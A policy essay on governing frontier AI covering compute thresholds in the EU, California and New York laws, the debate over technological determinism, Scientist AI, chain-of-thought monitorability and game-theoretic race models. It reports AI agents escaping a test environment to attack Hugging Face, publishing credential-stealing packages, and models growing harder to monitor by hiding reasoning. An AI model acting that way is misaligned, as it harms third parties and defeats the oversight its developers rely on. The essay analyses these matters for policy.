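A legislature that wants to supervise dangerous models must specify which models it will cover before anyone has tested them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best measure available for this. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (FLOP) in a week. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 53,000 of these chips for ten weeks, even if they ran at full speed throughout. The company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

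Heim and Koessler recommend the threshold only as a first filter, because some models above it will be harmless and some below it dangerous. They think regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, and tests to decide what precautions to require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who is more sceptical and calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". This is a strong objection to a law that bans models by size, but it has less force when a law uses size only to decide whom to question.

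### The rules and their status in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Notify the government, report how the weights are secured, share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
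| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical safety incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 FLOP; some duties also require revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's, plus registration and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

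Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's law relies on a framework that each large developer writes for itself. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and give reasons for any important change.

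A March 2026 amendment brought New York's law, which originally had different definitions and penalties, close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The state opened registration in November, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The law exempts incident reports from public records rules, so the public will not be able to request them (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). Illinois has since become the only US jurisdiction to require an independent audit of developers' safety practices. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three state laws together bring American regulation surprisingly close to the European model.

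Outsiders cannot easily tell which models these laws cover. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited estimates that a few models had passed 10^26 FLOP, while Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* stated that none had. Developers can easily calculate a model's compute, but they seldom publish it.

### How fast a fixed threshold weakens

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises as training methods and data improve. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes C₀ / g^t. With g = 3, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP three years later using 10^26 / 27, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and European thresholds.

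The older standard estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Newer estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets 1.6 by holding training data and model size fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates to get about 2.5, focusing mostly on the compute needed to run a model. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also counts better data and later stages of training, and guesses about 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the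 least compute between 2023 and 2025. It gets 16 or 60, depending on how it averages the results.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute that matches a 10^26 model after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 2.5-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 16-fold | 2 × 10^22 | 10 months |
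| 60-fold | 5 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The broader estimates suit this question better, because a developer can use better data as well as better algorithms to reach a capability while staying under the threshold. But they are less reliable. Ho warns that trend lines like MIRI's often rest on a few models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall in a year. A factor between 3 and 10 a year seems a reasonable working assumption. Even at the lower end, a threshold written into law in 2023 corresponded to a very different level of capability by late 2026.

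Gains from better algorithms may be much smaller for people with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past decade's progress to two changes, a new model architecture called the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of just 20, compared with thousands in the largest runs. So a compute threshold probably loses effectiveness faster against a well-funded rival than against a small group.

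Developers can also make up for less training by using more compute when the model runs. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 5 percent of attempts, and a program can check the answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough repeated attempts or longer reasoning, and notes that no existing threshold counts this compute. However, whoever uses the model must supply the extra compute every time. Heavy use of this kind still requires a large data centre, which is easier to monitor than a laptop.

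Distillation, which Chinese developers have used to keep up with American ones, weakens thresholds further. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities while using 3 percent of its training compute. If a frontier model could be distilled at the same ratio, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations would nearly match one trained with 10^26.

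Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but cutting it threefold a year would bring it to about 10^23 FLOP after six years. A hundred A100s could perform that much computation in five or six weeks, so regulators would then be supervising university laboratories. Heim and Koessler give this burden as one of several reasons to raise a threshold over time; another is evidence that models above it are safe. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

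The largest training runs have kept growing, so the newest and most capable models still cross 10^26 operations. A law meant to monitor those models can keep the same threshold for some time, but a law meant to keep a particular dangerous ability under supervision cannot.

### The interval before a capability spreads

Falling compute requirements still leave time to prepare. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that greater efficiency lets more people reach a given capability, but also lets the developers with the most compute reach new capabilities first. A dangerous ability should therefore appear at a few large companies before it becomes widespread. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, which governments and companies can use to build defences.

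The length of the buffer depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and becomes widely available once 10^23 FLOP is enough. That thousandfold drop takes 6.3 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, three years if it improves tenfold and about 20 months if it improves sixtyfold. Cheaper chips would shorten all three periods.

But most people do not have to train their own model, so the buffer ends as soon as someone publishes or steals the weights of a model with the same ability. The best Chinese models trail American ones by months, and many have open weights, so the buffer for general abilities is probably closer to months than to years. That is enough time to fix many software flaws if the people responsible are ready, but not enough to build a vaccine factory.

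Most of the duties in these laws can help governments notice that the buffer has begun, through test results and incident reports, but do not lengthen it. The exception is the duty to protect weights, which makes theft harder. None of this helps much if the first model with a dangerous ability escapes its developer's control, because the harm can then happen before the ability spreads.

### What developers have done differently

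Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, before California and New York passed their laws. California's SB 53 mostly turned an existing practice into an obligation. This has some value, since a company can quietly drop a voluntary promise but has to justify changing a framework that the law requires. The new obligation is not evidence that anyone trained or tested a model differently.

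Incident reports are a better test because they cover events a company might prefer to keep quiet. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, 700 of them in the attack. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and to the EU's AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

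California's law did not cover the breach because of how it defines a critical safety incident. A developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Another category of incident requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard for the developer to judge. New York's definition has the same injury requirements for theft and loss of control, so it probably would not cover a similar breach.

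The EU's law may not have required the report either. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. It was also unclear whether the main attacker counted, because it was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale during the incident, which gave the AI Office a stronger claim to a report.

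OpenAI did not report an incident two months earlier, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The AI Act may have prompted the Hugging Face report, but OpenAI had already disclosed that incident publicly, so it gave up little by also telling a regulator.

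The duties to evaluate models, secure weights and manage the risks of internal use come closest to changing the systems themselves. Outsiders cannot easily see their effect, and a developer can carry them out badly. LawAI points out that California requires summaries of only the internal risk assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a company that investigates less has less to report. Illinois's audits could help if auditors check what happened in the laboratory as well as whether the documents are complete.

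Delayed releases or altered training plans would be stronger evidence, but both are hard to attribute to these laws. None of the four rules requires permission to train or release a model, so any delay would have to come from the time testing takes or the fear of a penalty. A developer could also keep a model's training compute just under a threshold. Heim and Koessler consider this a minor problem, because a model trained with less compute by the same methods is usually less capable and so less dangerous. Their argument is weaker if the developer makes up for the lost capability with distillation or run-time compute.

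### The case against regulating early

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn thinks regulation could make catastrophe more likely. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues this through short invented stories, presented as illustrations of patterns rather than forecasts. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to spend her time on a legal requirement about recognising faces with tattoos. Congress wrote the rules before a crucial technical discovery, and everyone involved knows they are out of date. In another story, a law bans large models without a licence. Open-source developers cannot comply, and the biggest AI companies end up controlling most of the economy.

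The worry that AI rules would become outdated has already proved partly right. The EU wrote its definition of a serious incident for AI products with a specific purpose. After ChatGPT appeared, it added a chapter on general-purpose models but never adapted the definition. In the US, Biden's 2023 executive order set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. California and New York used the same number after the order was revoked, although by then it took far less compute to reach a given capability.

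In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues (2026) accept that acting too early can entrench bad policy, but point out that waiting can expose society to serious risks. They propose starting with laws that produce evidence. The Hugging Face case gives this approach some support, because it exposed the gap in SB 53 within a year of the law taking effect, and the governor has since ordered officials to recommend a wider definition. LawAI proposes that developers report specified events, such as a model's autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone is hurt, and that this duty cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models regardless of compute. It also wants officials to be able to add new types of incident without new legislation. Whether California adopts any of these proposals will show how easily an early rule can be changed.

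The American laws are less likely to favour large firms than the licensing scheme in the story, because they require no licence and California's law places most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The European law has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test, so it can reach smaller developers, which need a larger share of their staff to comply.

Nobody has published good figures on how much time safety researchers lose to compliance. Letting developers write their own frameworks makes them less likely to waste months on the wrong test. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency for a similar reason, that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But letting developers write their own frameworks also allows careless ones to choose easy tests. A stricter law would catch more of these developers but depend more on legislators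 knowing which tests matter, so this part of the objection becomes stronger as the rules become more specific.

### Three answers for compute thresholds

Compute thresholds have probably had little effect on when frontier models arrive, because they do not cap training. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that domestic rules cannot hold back development worldwide but can make developers within a jurisdiction more open and accountable.

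So far, the laws have mostly changed government institutions. Europe has an office that receives reports of dangerous incidents, and California and New York have assigned officials to do the same. These offices could matter a great deal if a future report leads a regulator to act in time. There is not yet good evidence that the laws have changed which models developers build or made a catastrophe less likely.

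When President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025, the duties it imposed ended, but its compute threshold survived in state law, and the large developers kept the safety frameworks they had adopted voluntarily. The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump issued an order seeking to override state AI regulation, and in March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a single national standard. If the state laws fell, most large developers would probably keep publishing frameworks, which help them win customers' trust. They would have less reason to keep reporting embarrassing incidents, although OpenAI has said it is willing to share some information voluntarily.

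## Whether rules can decide which kind of AI is built

Regulators can use compute thresholds to decide which models to examine, but the thresholds leave developers free to build any kind of model. A rule that changed how models are designed could lower the danger for as long as people kept using the new design. Some technologists think no rule can change designs for long, because physics and competition already determine what people will build.

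### The case for inevitability

The cautious version of this view is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. According to EA Forum, he proposed it in several works, including *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture covers only which capabilities people will eventually obtain, not when they will obtain them or how the technology will be designed.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone decides. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers delay the water but do not change where it ends up. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They stand to gain if readers conclude that resistance is pointless,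 so their evidence deserves a close look.

Much of the evidence concerns simultaneous invention. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to smelt aluminium with an electric current and molten cryolite. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton considered such multiple discoveries normal in science and thought the discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Societies also developed similar institutions and technologies without contact. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and tax officials before they met in 1519. AI seems to fit the pattern too,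 since Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

The rest of the argument is that competition punishes a country for refusing a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread online. To explain the obvious exceptions, Barnett and colleagues argue that governments could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an edge.

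They think the same reasoning rules out a future in which AI tools only assist people. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that companies that automate whole jobs will outcompete those that don't.

### What the evidence supports

Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that important capabilities seldom depend on one inventor, but weaker evidence that they must arrive in one form. A list of such inventions contains only things that people did invent, and designs that lost early leave few traces. Writing arose separately in several places, but people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia and on bamboo strips in China. Barnett and colleagues treat such differences as details, but in AI they may include whether anyone can see what a system is planning.

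Nuclear weapons have also been proposed as the true test of whether humanity can control a technology with no substitute. The result is mixed, since some countries built the bomb and others gave up their programmes under American pressure.

Drago, who has a start-up called Workshop Labs, rejects total determinism in *Technocalvinism* and argues that people can deliberately advance some technologies ahead of others. Jan Kulveit objects that the determinist argument does not allow for humanity becoming better at coordinating, although a well-coordinated civilisation could choose its path. That is a fair point about the long run, but it does not help regulators, who must work with today's level of coordination. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a writer who accepts much of technological determinism, points out that Barnett and colleagues argue at length that technology determines how societies turn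 out, but give no evidence that a fully automated society would be good. Someone could accept their forecast and still want AI agents to arrive ten years later.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that whether technology drives society depends above all on the scale considered, so technological determinists and their critics can both be right. Within one company or one decade, a great deal depends on politics and accident. Across many rival states and long periods, economic and military competition removes most of the freedom to choose, because groups with more effective technology conquer the others, outsell them or get them to copy it. Japan, for example, made few guns for about two centuries while it was isolated and at peace, but it rearmed soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

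On this account, a design is hard to resist if rivals compete fiercely and the design gives those who adopt it a large advantage. AI developers do compete fiercely, but the size of the advantage varies from one design choice to another. A rule that binds all the competitors can also remove the advantage.

### How the US Navy helped choose the world's reactors

Civilian nuclear power shows what can happen when nobody knows which design is best. In a reactor, atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator to slow the neutrons so that they split atoms more readily, and a coolant to carry away the heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Rival designs used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite cooled by gas.

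*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traces how light-water reactors came to dominate although many engineers considered them inferior. They had no clear lead at the start. A 1954 review estimated the cost of electricity at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour for one light-water design, 6.5 for a fast breeder and 10.3 for a design using sodium and graphite. The reviewer warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

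The US Navy had meanwhile chosen light water for its submarines and paid to develop it. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted more research before building a civilian plant at Shippingport, but others in government overruled it, and the plant used light water too. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. General Electric and Westinghouse, which had learned the technology from naval work, then offered utilities plants at a fixed price and bore any cost overruns. Electricity from one of these plants, Oyster Creek, was projected to cost 60 percent less than the commission had quoted a year earlier. American subsidies also helped both companies abroad, because the subsidies applied only to reactor types already tested in the United States.

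Cowan cites an estimate that the experience of building a first nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and that building a second cut it by another 4 percent. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100. After two plants, the next costs 100 × 0.88 × 0.96, or about 84.5. A rival design is inherently 10 percent cheaper, but nobody has built one, so its first plant costs 90. Every buyer therefore chooses light water, and the rival is never built. A subsidy of 6 would lower the price of the first rival plant to 84, just below that of light water. The second would then cost about 79 without a subsidy, and buyers would have reason to switch.

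Real reactor costs did not fall this neatly, and it is hard to show that another design would have done better. For example, Cowan's international comparison of reactor performance does not control for differences in national regulation. But light water has kept its lead, even among plants now under construction, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine, which reports that gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to win in the early years. Governments elsewhere made choices too. Hecht (2019), in *Political Designs*, treats the reactors of postwar France as instruments of national policy, and France later gave up its own gas-graphite design for light water.

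The reactor history fits the completion conjecture, because people would probably have obtained nuclear electricity even without the Navy. It does not fit the stronger claim that technology can develop in only one way. It is also a warning to regulators, because the Navy chose light water to get a good submarine engine, and that choice had side effects on land for decades. According to *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

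### Agents or a scientist without goals

An AI agent receives a goal, then repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program, and observes the result until it judges the task complete. Developers improve agents partly by rewarding success, which also teaches agents to get past obstacles. If an agent's goal differs from what its developers intended, this persistence makes it dangerous.

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI in 2025. It would explain and predict events without trying to cause any. One part, a world model, would generate theories that might explain the data. Another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system would consider several theories at once, weighted by how well the evidence supports them, so that it stayed uncertain when there was little evidence.

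Such a system could also check an agent's actions. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a power grid. The chance of serious harm is 1 percent under a theory with a weight of 0.7, and 40 percent under a rival theory with a weight of 0.3. The weighted estimate is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 12.7 percent. If the operator blocks anything above 5 percent, the system would block this action. A system that used only the theory with the higher weight would allow it, because its estimate would be 1 percent.

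This combination weakens the claim that agents must outcompete tools, since customers could keep the agent and add the check. But anyone with a good enough predictor can make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. A rule would therefore have to cover how people connect and use such a system as well as how developers train it.

Scientist AI is still a research programme. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it, with about $30 million from donors. Microsoft spent more than 2,500 times as much that year. The strongest models on the market in late 2026 all work as agents, and no Scientist AI yet competes with them. Because so little money has gone into Scientist AI, its absence from the market is weak evidence that it could not work.

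### Whether models keep reasoning in readable text

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. People or other models can read it for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), uses monitorability more broadly to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

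Early in 2026, the prospects for monitoring models by reading their reasoning looked fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March, found that frontier models had little ability to control what their written reasoning contained. By the end of the year, the outlook had worsened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI, which tests frontier models before release, had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

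Part of the decline seems to come from models becoming more capable. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they do write. They found that models with lower perplexity reason better without text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers try to lower perplexity in the first and longest stage of training, so they cannot simply give up the improvement to keep reasoning readable. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

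But developers also make choices that have nothing to do with perplexity. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Whether or not the report is right, no physical law requires a company to use that architecture.

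Developers can also train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards mutual information between reasoning and output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do. The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and it also helped models whose reasoning had not been degraded. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the method would work on the largest models or keep working as those models advance.

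The commitments so far are mostly to measure and report. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that Pachocki has since warned against a race towards models nobody can monitor, and that the EU's code of practice has developers file these evaluations with the AI Office. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond this kind of monitoring, according to draganover, who wants all frontier laboratories to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in their models. None of the European or American laws on compute thresholds requires a developer to keep a model's reasoning readable.

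### Why the safer design costs more, and what could pay for it

A non-agentic system needs a person to act on its answers. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and each takes an agent 10 seconds to do and a person another minute to check and approve. The agent alone finishes in about 17 minutes, while the supervised version takes almost two hours. The disadvantage is much smaller for a medical diagnosis or an economic forecast, where the customer mainly wants an answer. Requiring readable reasoning also has drawbacks, because writing out each step takes time and computing power, and a developer that rules out an architecture for being opaque loses any performance it would have added.

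The developer that chooses the safer design bears these costs alone, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower chance of catastrophe. Customers can easily compare price and speed, but they can hardly tell how easy a system is to monitor. A cautious company therefore risks losing business to a less cautious one, even if both would prefer that everyone be careful.

Karpf agrees with Mechanize that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", but draws the opposite conclusion, because rules affect what makes money. The simplest such rule would make monitorability a condition of sale. A regulator could plant violations in a test and require a monitor to catch a fixed share of them. The rule would not mention text, so developers could switch to a better method if they found one. Every company selling in that market, including foreign ones, would bear the cost.

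That rule would still miss models that developers use only internally, such as the unreleased one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Covering those models would require obligations that begin during training and inspectors with access inside the company. The rule would also do little about open-weight models, because people who download one can retrain it or build it into an agent.

Liability would also apply to internal models, but it deters the largest disasters least, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose an opaque design earns a developer an extra $1 billion a year but adds a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an accident that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would choose the safer design. But a company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected liability is only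 $0.5 billion a year, and the opaque design is more profitable.

Governments can also help a safer design by buying it and funding its development, as the US Navy did for light-water reactors. If public agencies bought only AI systems that met a monitoring standard, developers would have a guaranteed market while they improved those systems. Research grants could pay for the early, expensive versions of something like Scientist AI. As with the ozone treaty's substitutes, this works best if the safer product can eventually do the same job at a similar cost.

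O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI, because models nobody can monitor undermine accountability. Their argument supports binding rules, but Britain has not gone that far. In October, AISI proposed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to work with industry on practices that could later inform formal standards, and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. Voluntary standards can settle how to measure monitorability, but developers can still gain an advantage by ignoring it.

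### What a design rule could achieve

The Navy's programme probably made civilian nuclear power arrive sooner. It also changed which reactors people built, and the change lasted long after the first subsidies ended. No government has yet required or banned a basic AI design in this way, so there is no comparable result for AI. Such a rule would probably delay some products until the safer design became competitive.

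Whether a rule's effect would outlast the rule depends on the AI design it protects. A goal-free predictor that became cheap and reliable could keep its customers in science and medicine without legal protection. Readable reasoning is less likely to survive without a rule, because models have less need to write out their thoughts as pretraining improves. A rule protecting it might have to stay in force indefinitely, and might still fail in the end. But even a few more generations of readable models would give researchers time to develop other ways of seeing what a model is doing and check them against its written reasoning.

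## What models of AI races predict

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of the pressure on a careful developer to keep up with less careful rivals. The models help show which rules would change developers' own choices and which would only slow developers down for a time.

### Two developers and one choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks. It analyzes the race using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The same analysis applies to two companies.

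Two developers each choose a cautious or a fast pace. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A cautious developer with a fast rival comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either goes fast, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. If both developers are cautious, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If only one goes fast, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − c = 8 − c, and its cautious rival expects 4 − c. If both go fast, each expects 6 − c. The table shows one developer's expected payoff when the shared cost c is 1 and when it is 3.

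| Developer's choice | Cost 1, rival cautious | Cost 1, rival fast | Cost 3, rival cautious | Cost 3, rival fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Fast | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When the cost c is 1, each developer does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and get 5, although both would get 6 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race. When c is 3, each developer does best by matching its rival's choice. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, and both developers prefer the cautious one. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the amount a developer gains from better odds of winning when it alone goes fast. Here that amount is 2.

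In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than 1 for going fast would turn the game into a coordination game, and a fine of more than 2 would make caution the best choice whatever the rival did. If the government repealed the fine, the dilemma would return. If the race is a coordination game even without a fine, a temporary rule might be enough, as long as it got both developers to slow down together. Neither would then have a reason to speed up after the rule ended, provided each still trusted the other to be careful. Without that trust, caution is risky, because a cautious developer with a fast rival gets the worst result in the table.

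Developers can sometimes sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma if the race has many rounds. Abraham and colleagues consider a race in which each side threatens to go fast permanently if the other ever does. Suppose neither side receives any payoff before AGI arrives, and both expect 6 if they stay cautious. A developer that cheats by going fast expects 7 if AGI arrives before its rival reacts and 5 if it arrives later. Cheating then has the higher expected payoff only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the rival can react. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when AGI is far off, or when each side can quickly tell what the other is doing.

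People disagree about which of the two games describes AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is a coordination game for anyone who takes the danger seriously. Let W be the value of building a controllable superhuman AI first, D the harm if its developer loses control, and q the chance of losing control. If nobody builds it, the payoff is zero. Building it while the rival has stopped is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50 percent for someone who weighs the two equally.

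The harm of losing to a rival does not affect this threshold, because the rival has stopped. But the two sides may disagree about the danger. If one government puts the chance of losing control at 30 percent and the other at 1 percent, only the first has a reason to stop if its rival stops. A reader of the essay points out that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may also see victory as much more valuable.

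### Skill, safety and enmity

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.7 and then has an even chance of causing a disaster.

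A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A larger µ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

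Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and when they know every team's. These are the chances when µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
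| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

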